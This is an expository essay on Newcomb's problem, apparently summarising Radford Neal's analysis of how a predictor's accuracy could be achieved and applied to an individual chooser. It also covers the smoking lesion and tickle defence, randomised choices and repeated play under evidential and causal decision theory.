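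Among 1,000 participants, 40 one-box and 960 two-box. This predictor fills the opaque box for about 38 of the one-boxers and 56 of the two-boxers. So more two-boxers than one-boxers get the million, and 60 percent of the roughly 94 forecasts of one-boxing are wrong. EDT still recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $941,000, compared with $60,000 for two-boxing, because nearly all the one-boxers get the million, while 904 of the two-boxers get $1,000.

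### Finding out how people choose

To use this method, the predictor has to know how often people in each category one-box. Neal thinks asking them would be unwise, since their answers may not match what they would do with real money in front of them. Instead, his "resourceful and unscrupulous" predictor stages fake Newcomb problems for a sample of people, tells them it has some accuracy R, and perhaps bribes others to pose as past participants who vouch for its record. Then it watches what the sample does.

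The announced accuracy, R, may influence people's choices. If their choices keep the predictor from reaching R, it has to draw a new sample, announce a lower R, and try again until it can achieve the accuracy it announces. Neal admits that this might never happen for any R above 0.5005. He thinks this unlikely because, although people who believe the predictor is less accurate may two-box more often, there is little reason to expect them to become harder to predict.

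A broad category, such as graduate students in philosophy, will often contain many one-boxers and many two-boxers. Combining attributes gives narrower categories. Neal suggests sorting people by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Height can be useful even if it doesn't affect anyone's choice, for example because it is a clue to sex, which might affect it.

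Four such attributes give 16 categories, but twenty would give more than a million, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count the one-boxers in each. Neal proposes a statistical model that considers the attributes and the choice only two at a time. With twenty attributes, it has 231 parameters instead of about two million. The predictor can use the model to estimate each person's probability of one-boxing and group people by that estimate, from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. It can then measure each group's actual one-boxing rate in a fresh sample. The measured rates will be reliable even if the model is poor.

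All of this could be done with existing technology, given a great deal of money and, as Neal says, flexible ethical principles. A separate question is whether a participant who knows her own category can still apply R to herself.

### Why some participants must choose each way

If nobody one-boxed, the predictor would have no record with one-boxers, and R1 as a frequency would be zero divided by zero. A predictor that always forecast two-boxing would then never make a mistake, but a participant could not tell from its perfect record what she would find if she took only the opaque box.

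Neal therefore allows the organisers to restrict the pool, for instance to people who have read a book on decision theory, as long as it still includes some one-boxers, some two-boxers and some people inclined to think carefully. Without careful thinkers, the predictor's record would come only from people who choose on a whim, and philosophers are not asking what such people should do.

So the participants can't all be perfectly rational. If one choice is the rational one, perfectly rational people would all make it, and predicting their choices would be trivial. Neal expects that much of a good predictor's skill would lie in identifying which decision method, rational or not, each participant will use.

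A few one-boxers are enough to define R1 but not to measure it well. If only ten people have ever one-boxed and the predictor was right about nine of them, the estimate of R1 is 0.9, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to above 0.99. A participant who wants good evidence of the predictor's accuracy for both groups needs a reasonable number of people in each. Real opinion about Newcomb's problem is probably divided enough to provide that.

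### How accurate the predictor should be

Authors disagree about how far above 0.5005 the accuracy should be. Nozick wanted near-certainty, but many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner had calculated the threshold themselves and said they would take one box at any accuracy of 0.5005 or higher.

Later authors have mostly chosen an accuracy near 90 percent. Neal finds 90 percent in Arntzenius (2008) and in Ahmed's 2014 book, and 95 percent in a 2012 paper by Ahmed and Price. The predictor is sometimes described as more accurate than these figures suggest. Ahmed calls the 90 percent predictor "highly accurate", and in 2018 he used the same figure for a predictor that had "almost always" been right. Ahmed and Price defend one-boxing by arguing that its average return is higher, but Neal points out that this argument works just as well at 51 percent.

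Someone who takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 and both boxes when it is 0.6, as Nozick expected many people to do, is following neither EDT nor CDT, but she might be following a mixture of the two. By the 1990s, according to Slate, Nozick had come to think that both arguments deserve some weight. At an accuracy of 0.6, one-boxing is $199,000 better by EDT, and two-boxing is $1,000 better by CDT. She will therefore take both boxes only if she gives CDT more than 199 times the weight she gives EDT. At 0.99, EDT's margin for one-boxing rises to $979,000 while CDT's margin for two-boxing stays the same, so she will take one box only if the ratio is below 979. A mixture can explain her choices only if it is almost entirely CDT.

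It is better not to set R too close to the threshold, because a small error could then change what EDT recommends. Neal allows R1 and R2 to differ slightly from R, since nobody could measure them exactly. If R is 0.51 and R1 and R2 might each be off by 0.01, both could be 0.50, and EDT would then recommend taking two boxes. If R is 0.9, an error of that size would not change the recommendation.

There are also reasons not to set the accuracy too high. On Neal's view, near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant, and then CDT may also recommend taking one box. He adds that if the problem is to teach anything about practical decisions, it shouldn't depend on extremely high accuracy, because such decisions seldom involve it. However, a participant can more easily believe that she is no exception if the predictor is right 99.99 percent of the time. A figure of 0.9 seems a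 fair compromise, though sorting people into categories may not achieve it. Neal's example with the large and small groups reaches only 0.770, which is still far more than the conflict needs.

### Does the problem leave the probabilities open?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, raise a more radical objection than Levi's. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions, because the problem doesn't specify how the choice and the prediction are related.

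They start from the joint distribution of choice and forecast, which gives the probability of each of the four combinations. A reasoner they call Fearful breaks it up as

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

The predictor's method fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and Fearful controls only the probability of choosing one way or the other. If the method is accurate enough, Fearful does best to one-box. A reasoner they call Realist holds that one can choose independently of the forecast, so that

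P(choice, forecast) = P(choice) × P(forecast)

and does best to two-box, whatever the probability of each forecast. Wolpert and Benford say that one can state the problem in Fearful's terms or in Realist's, but not in both at once. On either statement it has a clear answer, and the paradox disappears.

The average-accuracy rule shows why the two descriptions are incompatible. If the choice is independent of the forecast, R1, the accuracy for one-boxers, is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and R2, the accuracy for two-boxers, is the probability that it forecasts two-boxing. These add up to 1, so their average is one half. Realist's predictor therefore has no skill, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes too.

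Neal replies that this reading throws away the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers don't need it anyway. Suppose that half of 1,000 participants one-box and that R1 and R2 are both 0.9:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 450 | 50 |
| Took both boxes | 50 | 450 |

A two-boxer can accept every number in this table, including the strong correlation between choice and forecast. She says that each of the 450 one-boxers who found a full box would have had $1,000 more by taking both, because taking both would not have emptied it. CDT assumes only that the choice has no effect on the forecast, so the choice can still be evidence of what was forecast. Neal quotes David Lewis, who insisted that CDT must define utility using unconditional probabilities rather than probabilities conditional on the act.

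So Fearful and Realist can agree on all four joint probabilities and still disagree about which probabilities should guide a choice, which is the dispute between EDT and CDT.

Wolpert and Benford also claim that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, meaning that their two descriptions conflict at any accuracy. That isn't quite true, because Realist's description fits when the predictor has no skill. Accuracy also affects what Fearful should do. By Wolpert and Benford's own account, Fearful's argument works only if the predictor is accurate enough, and by Fearful's formula, taking both boxes is better when the average of R1 and R2 is below 0.5005.

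## Making the accuracy hold for the person who is choosing

A predictor can be right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers, yet a participant may be unable to use the figure 0.9, because it describes a large group of people. To apply EDT, she needs her own probabilities that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and if she takes both, given everything she knows about herself. In 1981, as Neal explains, Ellery Eells separated "Type-A" beliefs about a randomly selected participant from "Type-B" beliefs about the particular person who is deciding, and only her Type-B beliefs should guide her choice.

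Neal turns this into a condition. Let C be the event that the forecast is right, and let B be everything the participant knows that might bear on it. Then

Pr(C | one-boxing & B) = Pr(C | two-boxing & B) = R

B includes the rules of the game, but it may also include that she lives in Paris, disliked her decision theory course and is leaning towards one box. Such facts may help her guess what she will do, and so what the predictor forecast. The condition is that her act screens off the rest of her knowledge from the forecast, meaning that it gives her no further evidence about the forecast once her act is given.

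Authors seldom state this condition, though some build it into the story. Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) describes a predictor that has often been right about the participant and about other people, "many of whom are similar to you". In his later version for Gardner, the predictor has been right about the participant in other situations and about other people in this one, so she has to combine the two records to estimate how accurate it is for her here. Leslie's narrator doesn't have to infer this, because he has faced the same boxes twenty thousand times.

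William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner's column, thought that one-boxers go wrong at this point because they compare the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take both, and never work out what each act would pay a given individual. But if Neal's condition holds, the group averages are also the individual's expected payoffs conditional on each act, so a follower of EDT makes no mistake about whom the figures describe.

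### How knowing one's category removes the conflict

Neal's predictor with a large and a small group, which is 77.0 percent accurate for both acts, shows how the condition can fail. It fills the box for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9 percent of the large one. Among 1,000 participants, the full boxes are distributed like this:

| | People | Expected number of full boxes | Share full |
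|---|---|---|---|
| Large group, took one box | 40 | 5.6 | 13.9% |
| Large group, took both | 760 | 105.6 | 13.9% |
| Small group, took one box | 110 | 110 | 100% |
| Small group, took both | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Everyone who took one box | 150 | 115.6 | 77.0% |
| Everyone who took both | 850 | 195.6 | 23.0% |

In the population as a whole, one-boxers find the million far more often than two-boxers do. Within each group they find it equally often. A participant who knows that she belongs to the large group, and who knows how the predictor treats that group, therefore learns nothing about the box from her own choice. Her EDT values are

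V(one-boxing) = 0.139 × $1,000,000 = $139,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.139 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $140,000

and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. Someone who knows that she is in the small group is certain that the box is full, so for her the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000.

The rule about average accuracy leads to the same conclusion. For a member of the large group, the forecast is right with probability 0.139 if she takes one box and 0.861 if she takes both. These average one half, the same as for a predictor with no skill. The predictor's skill comes entirely from telling the two groups apart, so it is no further use to a participant who can already do that.

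### Which kinds of ignorance restore the condition

Suppose that the same participant knows the sizes of both groups, how often their members one-box and how the predictor treats them, but has no idea which group she belongs to. Her choice is now evidence about that. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 come from the small group, so if she takes one box, her probability that it is full is

0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

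If she takes both boxes, she is probably in the large group, and the figure is

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

The forecast is therefore right with probability 0.770 whichever choice she makes, and EDT favours one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $770,000 against $231,000 for two-boxing. Neal proves that this holds for any number of categories. It also holds if she doesn't know the sizes or the rates, because the answer is the same for every value they might have. She will know her own age and height, but she may well not know her brain volume or which variant of a gene she carries.

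In a harder case, she knows her category but not how often its members one-box. Her own choice is then a sample of one from that category. If she takes one box, she should think it somewhat more likely that people like her do so, and so that the predictor forecast she would.

To see how strong this evidence is, Neal imagines a participant who starts with no opinion, treating every one-boxing rate in each category as equally likely. She then learns that the predictor has an accuracy of 0.7, and rules out any rates that would make 0.7 unattainable. Finally, she takes account of her own act. With two categories, her probability that the forecast is right comes out as follows, and it is the same for both acts:

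| Sizes of the categories | If she is in the larger one | If she is in the smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.704 | 0.620 |

The two figures in each row, weighted by the sizes of the categories, average 0.7. To reach that overall accuracy, a predictor must do reasonably well on the larger category, but it can do worse on the smaller one. Someone who knows that she belongs to a 20 percent minority should therefore trust the predictor less than its record suggests.

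The condition thus fails for the minority participant, but the theories still conflict. At an accuracy of 0.631, EDT values one-boxing at $631,000 and two-boxing at $370,000. The condition fails by a wider margin when the participant has definite opinions about how people choose. In Neal's most extreme example, she starts out expecting two-boxing to be more common in both categories, especially in the larger one, and knows that she is in the smaller. Her probability that the forecast is right is then 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. EDT still prefers one-boxing, by $769,000 to $714,000. The theories conflict as long as her two personal accuracies average more than 0.5005, which they do in every example of this kind that Neal computes. His stricter condition also ensures that the announced R is the right number for her to use.

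Neal also shows that this number is exactly right for someone who knows her category if nothing she knows distinguishes one category from another. She must believe that the categories are the same size, or have no more reason to think one of them large than any other, and she must have the same expectations about how people choose in each. Learning her category then tells her nothing useful, so she is in the same position as someone who doesn't know it. A related result explains why the table needs only one figure for both acts. If her expectations about each category favour neither one-boxing nor two-boxing, her act makes no difference to how far she should trust the forecast, though that degree of trust may differ from R.

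Participants may well know little about how others choose. Nozick found opinion almost evenly divided, with many on each side thinking the other side silly, which suggests that neither had realised how common the opposite view was. Robert Stalnaker, one of the founders of CDT, recalls that when he first heard the problem, he saw nothing puzzling about a 90 percent accurate predictor. He assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so the predictor could simply forecast that for everybody. If he had faced the boxes with that belief, he would have been nearly sure that the opaque one was empty whatever he did, and under EDT he should have taken both.

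### What the participant knows and the predictor doesn't

A participant also knows many things about herself that no predictor could find out by ordinary means. Neal extends his model by letting her belong to a second, private category, such as people who have read Nozick's paper and developed a headache while deliberating. If the private categories are equally large and she has no opinion about how their members choose, her probability that the forecast is right stays at 0.7. If she knows that she has a private trait that only 20 percent of people share, that probability drops to 0.562. The drop is larger than for a minority category that the predictor uses, because the predictor can't adjust its forecasts to a private trait. EDT still favours taking one box, with an expected payoff of $562,000 against $439,000 for taking both.

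The philosophy student in the game-show story by Viger and colleagues knew how philosophy students choose, so she could work out that her box was empty. Neal tries to repair the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who is new to philosophy and hasn't heard what her classmates think. She no longer knows what is in the box, but she may doubt that she is a typical philosophy student. The oracle could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students and still be bad at predicting former intelligence officers.

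How seriously to take such doubts depends on R. A predictor that is right about 900 of 1,000 people could be wrong about all 50 people who share some trait and right about 900 of the other 950. A participant with an unusual background can therefore accept the record and still suspect that she is one of the exceptions. If the predictor is right about 9,999 people in 10,000, a trait that always leads to a wrong prediction can belong to at most one person in 10,000.

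Deliberating can also give her private knowledge. She might think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and new to her, and conclude that a predictor who judges her by her bowling scores can't have anticipated it. If she is right, the forecast was less likely to be two-boxing than R implies, and her choice of both boxes is weaker evidence that the opaque one is empty. But she may be wrong, because people who think up such arguments may be common in her category.

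Neal suggests that the predictor keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that traits which are rare in the population are common within them. Neither measure guarantees that the condition holds for everybody. He accepts that a few participants may have odd beliefs about themselves, but the condition must hold for people who follow one of the decision theories being tested. That could be hard to achieve. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years, and who knows that the predictor reads journals, already has good reason before she chooses to think that the opaque box is empty, so EDT would probably advise her to take both boxes.

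### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The philosopher's publications play the same role in her choice as the desire to smoke plays in a much older argument about EDT. Nozick gave an early version of the smoking case in his paper and repeated it in Gardner's column. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son would slightly prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick says it would be "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because an academic career would be a sign of the gene, since his father's identity was settled long ago.

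The usual version today is the smoking lesion, which Spohn varied. A lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Susan would get a little enjoyment from smoking, but she wants very much to avoid cancer. CDT implies that she should smoke, and almost everyone agrees. EDT appears to imply that she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. If EDT does imply this, the case counts against it more clearly than Newcomb's problem does, because people disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem.

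The tickle defence denies that EDT gives this advice. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* credits it to Richard Jeffrey and Eells. If the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them an urge to smoke, the "tickle". Susan can feel whether she has the urge. Once she has noticed it, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence.

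Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 200 people in 1,000 have the lesion, and that the urge occurs in 180 of them but in only 80 of the other 800. Three quarters of the people with the urge smoke, and so do a tenth of those without it, whether or not they have the lesion:

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 195 | 135 (69%) | 65 | 45 (69%) |
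| Don't feel it | 74 | 2 (3%) | 666 | 18 (3%) |
| Everyone | 269 | 137 (51%) | 731 | 63 (9%) |

Overall, smokers are nearly six times as likely as non-smokers to have the lesion. Among people who feel the urge, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have it. The urge plays the same part as the category in Neal's example, and knowing about it removes the conflict between EDT and CDT in the same way. Writing D for everything Susan knows about her own beliefs and desires,

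Pr(cancer | smoking & D) = Pr(cancer | not smoking & D)

so D screens off her act from the cancer. Newcomb's problem requires the reverse, that her act screen off D from the forecast.

Eells wanted the defence to cover more than smoking. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, he says that he would take both boxes, but he doesn't think this is a reason to give up EDT, whose verdicts he believes agree in general with those of dominance and CDT. Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) sets out the argument. The premises are that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, that she knows this, and that she is sufficiently aware of all three. If she sometimes fails to carry out a choice, her slips must also not be biased towards either act. It should follow that she learns nothing new from an act about a state the act doesn't cause. EDT would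 then recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem too, and the problem could not be used to test EDT against CDT.

### How much self-knowledge the defence needs

There are objections to each of these premises. The premise about slips fails in a case from Bas van Fraassen, which Armendt discusses. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each may also slip, choosing one act but doing the other, and their slips are highly correlated. A slip doesn't come from a prisoner's beliefs or desires, so even full knowledge of them doesn't remove the evidence his act gives about his partner's.

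Eells and Elliott Sober, who restated the defence in *Common causes and decision theory* (1986), answered that the situation of an agent who expects such slips is not well suited to standards of rational choice. Armendt replies that unless the slips make one act inevitable, the agent still has a decision to make, and EDT still gets it wrong. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), has a simpler answer for the corresponding smoking case: if a gene can interfere between intention and act, one's real options are to try to smoke or not, and trying is no evidence of the gene. The question hardly arises in Newcomb's problem, because a free participant's act follows from her decision.

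Self-knowledge is the more vulnerable premise. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, disputes that a rational person must know her own desires. Under EDT, she should do what has the highest expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do this consistently without being able to describe them. Ahmed suggests that she would discover a hidden desire by deliberating, because she would notice her growing confidence that she was going to smoke. The commentary replies that smoking is still bad news until she is certain, and by then she has already decided.

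Ahmed also offers an argument that assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose that, under EDT, Susan should abstain, and she knows that if she abstains, it will be because smoking is bad news. Abstaining would then show her only that she tends to follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the lesion. But then smoking is not bad news, which contradicts the supposition.

The commentary gives a more detailed case in reply. The gene produces a desire so overwhelming that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so even EDT recommends that carriers smoke. You are not a carrier, but you don't know that. Abstaining would therefore be excellent news, and EDT recommends it, while CDT recommends smoking. The case seems consistent, though it requires someone who can't tell whether she has an overwhelming desire, and people usually notice such desires.

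Neal doubts that the defence explains why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke. He suspects people see that smoking does no harm, reason causally, and find an evidential justification afterwards. *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of Eells's book, reports that Jeffrey himself thought CDT gave the right answer in problems of this kind.

### When the common cause acts on the decision rule

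Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for cases like Susan's, but he doesn't apply it to Newcomb's problem, where he recommends taking one box. He holds that anyone facing the boxes has "no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him" from the others who have faced them, which is close to Neal's condition. On his view, the defence works when the common cause operates through beliefs and desires the agent is aware of. A smoking lesion case in which the agent can feel the tickle therefore can't show which theory is right.

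A common cause, such as a lesion, could instead affect which decision rule people follow, so that people with the same beliefs and desires choose differently. Nozick discussed this possibility in 1969. Ahmed calls it absurd for smoking, because a realistic lesion would also have to increase smoking among people who had never heard that smoking was a sign of anything. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to these people, so switching from one rule to the other would not change whether they smoke.

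Neal replies with a story in which everyone knows about the correlation and knows that smoking is harmless. Everyone wants to smoke but wants far more to avoid cancer. Interviews find no difference in belief or desire between smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule such as CDT, which recommends smoking. Nobody has a tickle to notice, so smoking remains evidence of the lesion right up to the moment of decision, and EDT and CDT appear to give opposite advice. The story is far-fetched, as Neal admits, but not much more so than the ordinary one.

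Eells had considered and rejected the idea in 1982. He argued that a common cause can affect a rational person's probabilities and desires, but not her choice of decision rule, because being rational already determines the rule. His argument holds only if everyone involved has correctly settled whether to follow EDT or CDT. Neal points out that, whichever side is right, the debate over Newcomb's problem has shown that careful people can be wrong about this for a long time.

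The objection matters because Newcomb's problem is much closer to the story about rules than to Susan's case. All the participants want money and believe the same account of the boxes, so if they choose differently, it must be mainly because they reason differently. A participant who looks inward for a tickle will find only the desires and beliefs that everyone else has.

She might still know which rule she follows, and that knowledge could screen off her act just as an urge does. Ahmed answers this in a different setting, where two prisoners share a way of deliberating that involves some chance. A prisoner who knows his own beliefs, desires and passing inclinations still doesn't know which choice they will lead to, and can find out only by deciding. Until then, either choice is evidence of what his partner will do. The same applies to a participant who is free to reconsider. This helps her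 less the more firmly she is committed to one rule, so the philosopher with thirty years of publications is a difficult case.

Talbott (1987), in *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems*, separates the two kinds of case differently. He argues that examples with genetically influenced choices are equivalent to a game in which the predictor interferes to make the participant choose as forecast, rather than really predicting her choice, and that EDT and CDT, properly qualified, disagree only about genuine prediction. His description fits a gene that pushes people into smoking regardless of what they conclude. It fits less well if the gene affects how they reason, since they then choose by their own deliberation.

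### Choosing at random

A participant can also create private knowledge on purpose by letting chance decide. Suppose 1,000 participants all do this, half taking one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two halves apart perfectly, and predicts one-boxing for the first half and two-boxing for the second. About 500 people take one box, of whom 400 come from the first half and find the opaque box full. About 500 take both, of whom 400 come from the second half and find the opaque box empty. The predictor is therefore 80 percent accurate for both acts.

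But a participant who has settled on a probability of 0.8 necessarily knows which half she is in, since her chosen probability is in effect her category, and she can infer that the box is full. The forecast is then certain to be right if chance selects one-boxing and certain to be wrong if it selects two-boxing. EDT now values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000.

Neal observes that something survives. Before chance has decided, her probability that the forecast will be right is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which equals R. He therefore considers a weaker condition,

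Pr(C | B) = R

where B includes her decision to randomise. It requires only that nothing she knows should change her overall confidence in the forecast, without requiring the same confidence for each act. A participant can satisfy it and still have no use for R in EDT's formula once chance has spoken. The weaker condition therefore doesn't preserve the conflict over which boxes to take.

The theories can still disagree about how to randomise. Let p be the probability with which she takes one box, and suppose that the predictor can read p exactly. What EDT recommends then depends on how the predictor responds to it. The simplest policy is to fill the box whenever p is above one half. Nozick's policy is to leave it empty for anyone expected to randomise. In a variant that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2013, the predictor itself randomises, and fills the box with probability p. EDT's values for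 some choices of p are:

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Filled if p is above ½ | Nozick's penalty | Aaronson's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $490 | $510,490 |
| 0.8 | $1,000,200 | $200 | $800,200 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 more than the full million | $1,000,000 |

Under Nozick's penalty, a participant who is certain to take only the opaque box gets exactly the million, as she does under the other two policies. CDT recommends p = 0 under all three, because her choice of p doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, and lowering p increases her chance of also getting the money in the transparent one.

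Under the first policy, a follower of EDT does best by randomising with p just above one half, which gets her the million and an almost even chance of the extra thousand. EDT and CDT still disagree, but EDT no longer recommends simply taking one box. Nozick's penalty removes her reason to randomise, since she loses the million if she randomises at all. Neal finds the penalty an unmotivated restriction, rather like leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating, but it usefully restores the original choice between one box and two.

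Aaronson's variant achieves the same result without punishing anybody. Under EDT, the expected payoff is

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

which is highest when p is 1. The drawback is that R loses its meaning for people who randomise. The forecast matches the act with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8 and only 0.5 when p is one half.

Neal thinks most discussions can ignore the matter, because the usual arguments lead people to prefer one act outright. That seems right for a predictor who works from library records and bowling scores and can't read p. Such a predictor also couldn't enforce Nozick's penalty, particularly against someone who randomises in her head, for example by deciding to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She is unlikely to know whether the sum is even until she has added them.

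## Ruling out repeated play

If a participant expects to play again, any effect of her current choice on the next forecast matters under CDT. Neal therefore requires that she have no motive to influence the predictor's later expectations of her or what any other participant will receive. He adds that this probably means nobody can play more than once.

The condition concerns the player's motives, so the number of games she plays doesn't determine whether she meets it. She can meet it after a hundred games if she knows that this one is her last. But if she cares about someone whose box the predictor will fill partly based on her choice, she can fail it even when she plays only once.

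### What a better forecast next time is worth

Suppose she will play again next week for the same prizes. Write g₁ for the chance that next week's opaque box is full if she one-boxes today, and g₂ for the chance if she two-boxes today. One-boxing today costs her $1,000. She will take next week's opaque box in any case, so CDT recommends one-boxing today whenever

(g₁ − g₂) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

Giving up the $1,000 is worth it if doing so raises the chance of a full box next time by more than 0.1 percentage points. If it raises that chance from 50 to 51 percent, CDT values one-boxing at $9,000 more than two-boxing and so agrees with EDT. A smaller prize makes CDT's recommendation less sensitive to effects on the next round. With $10,000 in place of the million, the chance would have to rise by more than 10 percentage points for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

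She doesn't need to be sure there will be another game. If its probability is c, one-boxing today has the higher expected payoff when c × (g₁ − g₂) is greater than 0.001. Against a predictor that always expects her to repeat her last choice, g₁ − g₂ is 1, so any probability above one in a thousand is enough. If the problem doesn't mention further games, she could still suspect a chance that large. Arbital's version removes that suspicion by explicitly ruling out a second game.

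Mackie took a similar view in 1977. According to Wikipedia's article on the problem, he grouped a predictor that learns from earlier rounds with backward causation and a hidden trapdoor that removes the million. In each case, taking both boxes helps cause the loss of the million, so there is nothing left to dispute. Neal reports that Mackie considered repeated play but thought it was not in the spirit of the problem.

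### Five games with a known end

How far repetition changes the advice depends on how the predictor learns. Take a series of five games, and suppose the participant knows there will be no sixth. The predictor guesses in the first game and afterwards forecasts that she will do whatever she did last time. Leaving out the first opaque box, which she takes under every plan, her winnings are:

| Plan | Winnings |
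|---|---|
| Both boxes every time | $5,000 |
| One box every time | $4,000,000 |
| One box four times, then both | $4,001,000 |
| Both, one, both, one, both | $2,003,000 |

CDT recommends the third plan. In each of the first four games, she gives up $1,000 to put $1 million in the next game's box. No game follows the fifth, so she takes both boxes. Under the alternating plan, every forecast after the first is wrong, but she earns only about half as much.

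EDT also recommends the third plan. The player remembers her last choice, so from the second game onwards she already knows what is in the opaque box, and her present choice gives her no further evidence about it. In the last game, taking only the opaque box brings no later benefit, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, as does EDT, and no game in the series is a Newcomb problem.

A predictor might learn more gradually, filling the box with a probability equal to the share of the player's earlier choices that were one-boxing. In a series of n games, her second-to-last choice then changes the chance that the box is full in the last game by 1/(n − 1), which is 25 percentage points when n is 5. CDT recommends one-boxing in all but the last game of any series of up to 1,000 games. In a series of 20,000, as many games as Leslie's narrator had played, CDT recommends taking both boxes in the last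 20, because by then her record is so long that one more choice hardly changes the share of one-boxing.

Now suppose that the predictor ignores her record and examines her again before each game, with an accuracy of 0.9. If her choices have no effect on later examinations, the series is five separate Newcomb problems. CDT recommends two-boxing every time, for an expected total of $505,000, and EDT recommends one-boxing every time, for $4,500,000. Repetition alone therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

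Today's choice could still affect next week's prediction through her habits. If one-boxing today makes her more inclined to one-box next week, the next examination will probably detect the change. Each percentage point added to her probability of one-boxing next week raises the chance of a full box by 0.8 points, which is worth $8,000. It also costs her $10, because she will leave the transparent box slightly more often. An increase of about an eighth of a percentage point is therefore enough to make up for the $1,000 she gives up today. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn argues that a rational strategy should generally take account of how one's acts will change one's later beliefs and desires. His example is a former smoker who refuses a cigarette she would enjoy because she fears becoming addicted again. He applies the same approach to repeated Newcomb problems.

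The known end matters most if the predictor can follow her reasoning. Suppose it knows that she follows CDT. It can work out that she will take both boxes in the fifth game, when she has nothing further to gain, so it will leave the opaque box empty in that game whatever she does earlier. Her fourth choice therefore can't improve the fifth forecast, and she should take both boxes in the fourth game too. The same argument applies to each earlier game, so she takes both boxes all five times and wins $5,000.

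Game theorists call this backward induction. It requires both she and the predictor to be very confident. If one-boxing in the fourth game would make the predictor doubt its view of her enough to raise the chance of a full box in the fifth game by more than 0.1 percentage points, CDT recommends one-boxing in the fourth, and the argument fails at its first step.

Mackie thought the player would do best to develop a character that fooled the predictor, by seeming set on taking only the opaque box and then taking both at the last minute. In a repeated game, the player would have to appear each time as "a reformed character" and then yield to temptation again. If the trick gets the opaque box filled with probability r, and honest one-boxing gets it filled with probability h, the trick is better in each game only when r is greater than h − 0.001. So it works only on a predictor that learns almost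 nothing from being fooled. The copying predictor would ignore the show of reform and leave the box empty after every lapse.

### Watching other people play

The participant needs evidence that the predictor is accurate. She can get it from other people's games, provided that each person plays once and she has reason to think the results apply to her. A record of the predictor's past forecasts about her in this game can create two problems. If the predictor uses that record, she may be able to work out from memory what is in the box, and if she expects to play again, she has a reason to build a reputation.

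In Arbital's version, the predictor has run 67 earlier experiments without a mistake. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next forecast is right is 68/69, or about 0.986. But the chooser needs a separate probability for each act. If seven of the 67 people one-boxed and 60 two-boxed, the rule gives 8/9, or about 0.889, for one-boxers and 61/62, or about 0.984, for two-boxers. The average is far above the 0.5005 required for evidential decision theory (EDT) to recommend one-boxing. She could learn all this by watching other people play, and nothing she did while watching would affect the forecast about her.

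The predictor may then use her choice as evidence about people like her. Suppose it fills each philosophy student's box with a probability equal to the share of earlier students who one-boxed. If she is the hundredth student, her choice changes the next student's chance of a full box by one percentage point, which is worth $10,000 to that student. If she values another student's dollar at more than ten cents of her own, CDT recommends one-boxing. Limiting each person to one game is therefore not enough by itself.

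### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Repetition might also explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both inform than if both stay silent. David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that this is two Newcomb problems side by side, with silence corresponding to one-boxing. Standard game theory recommends informing in a single game. But if the game continues indefinitely and the players care enough about the future, staying silent can be rational, because each can respond later to what the other does now.

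A paper from a 2004 conference, published in *Philosophy of Science*, applies this to the boxes and recommends taking both in a single game but only one if the game repeats indefinitely. Nozick's story doesn't make clear which kind of game it is, so the answer that seems right to people depends on which kind they picture.

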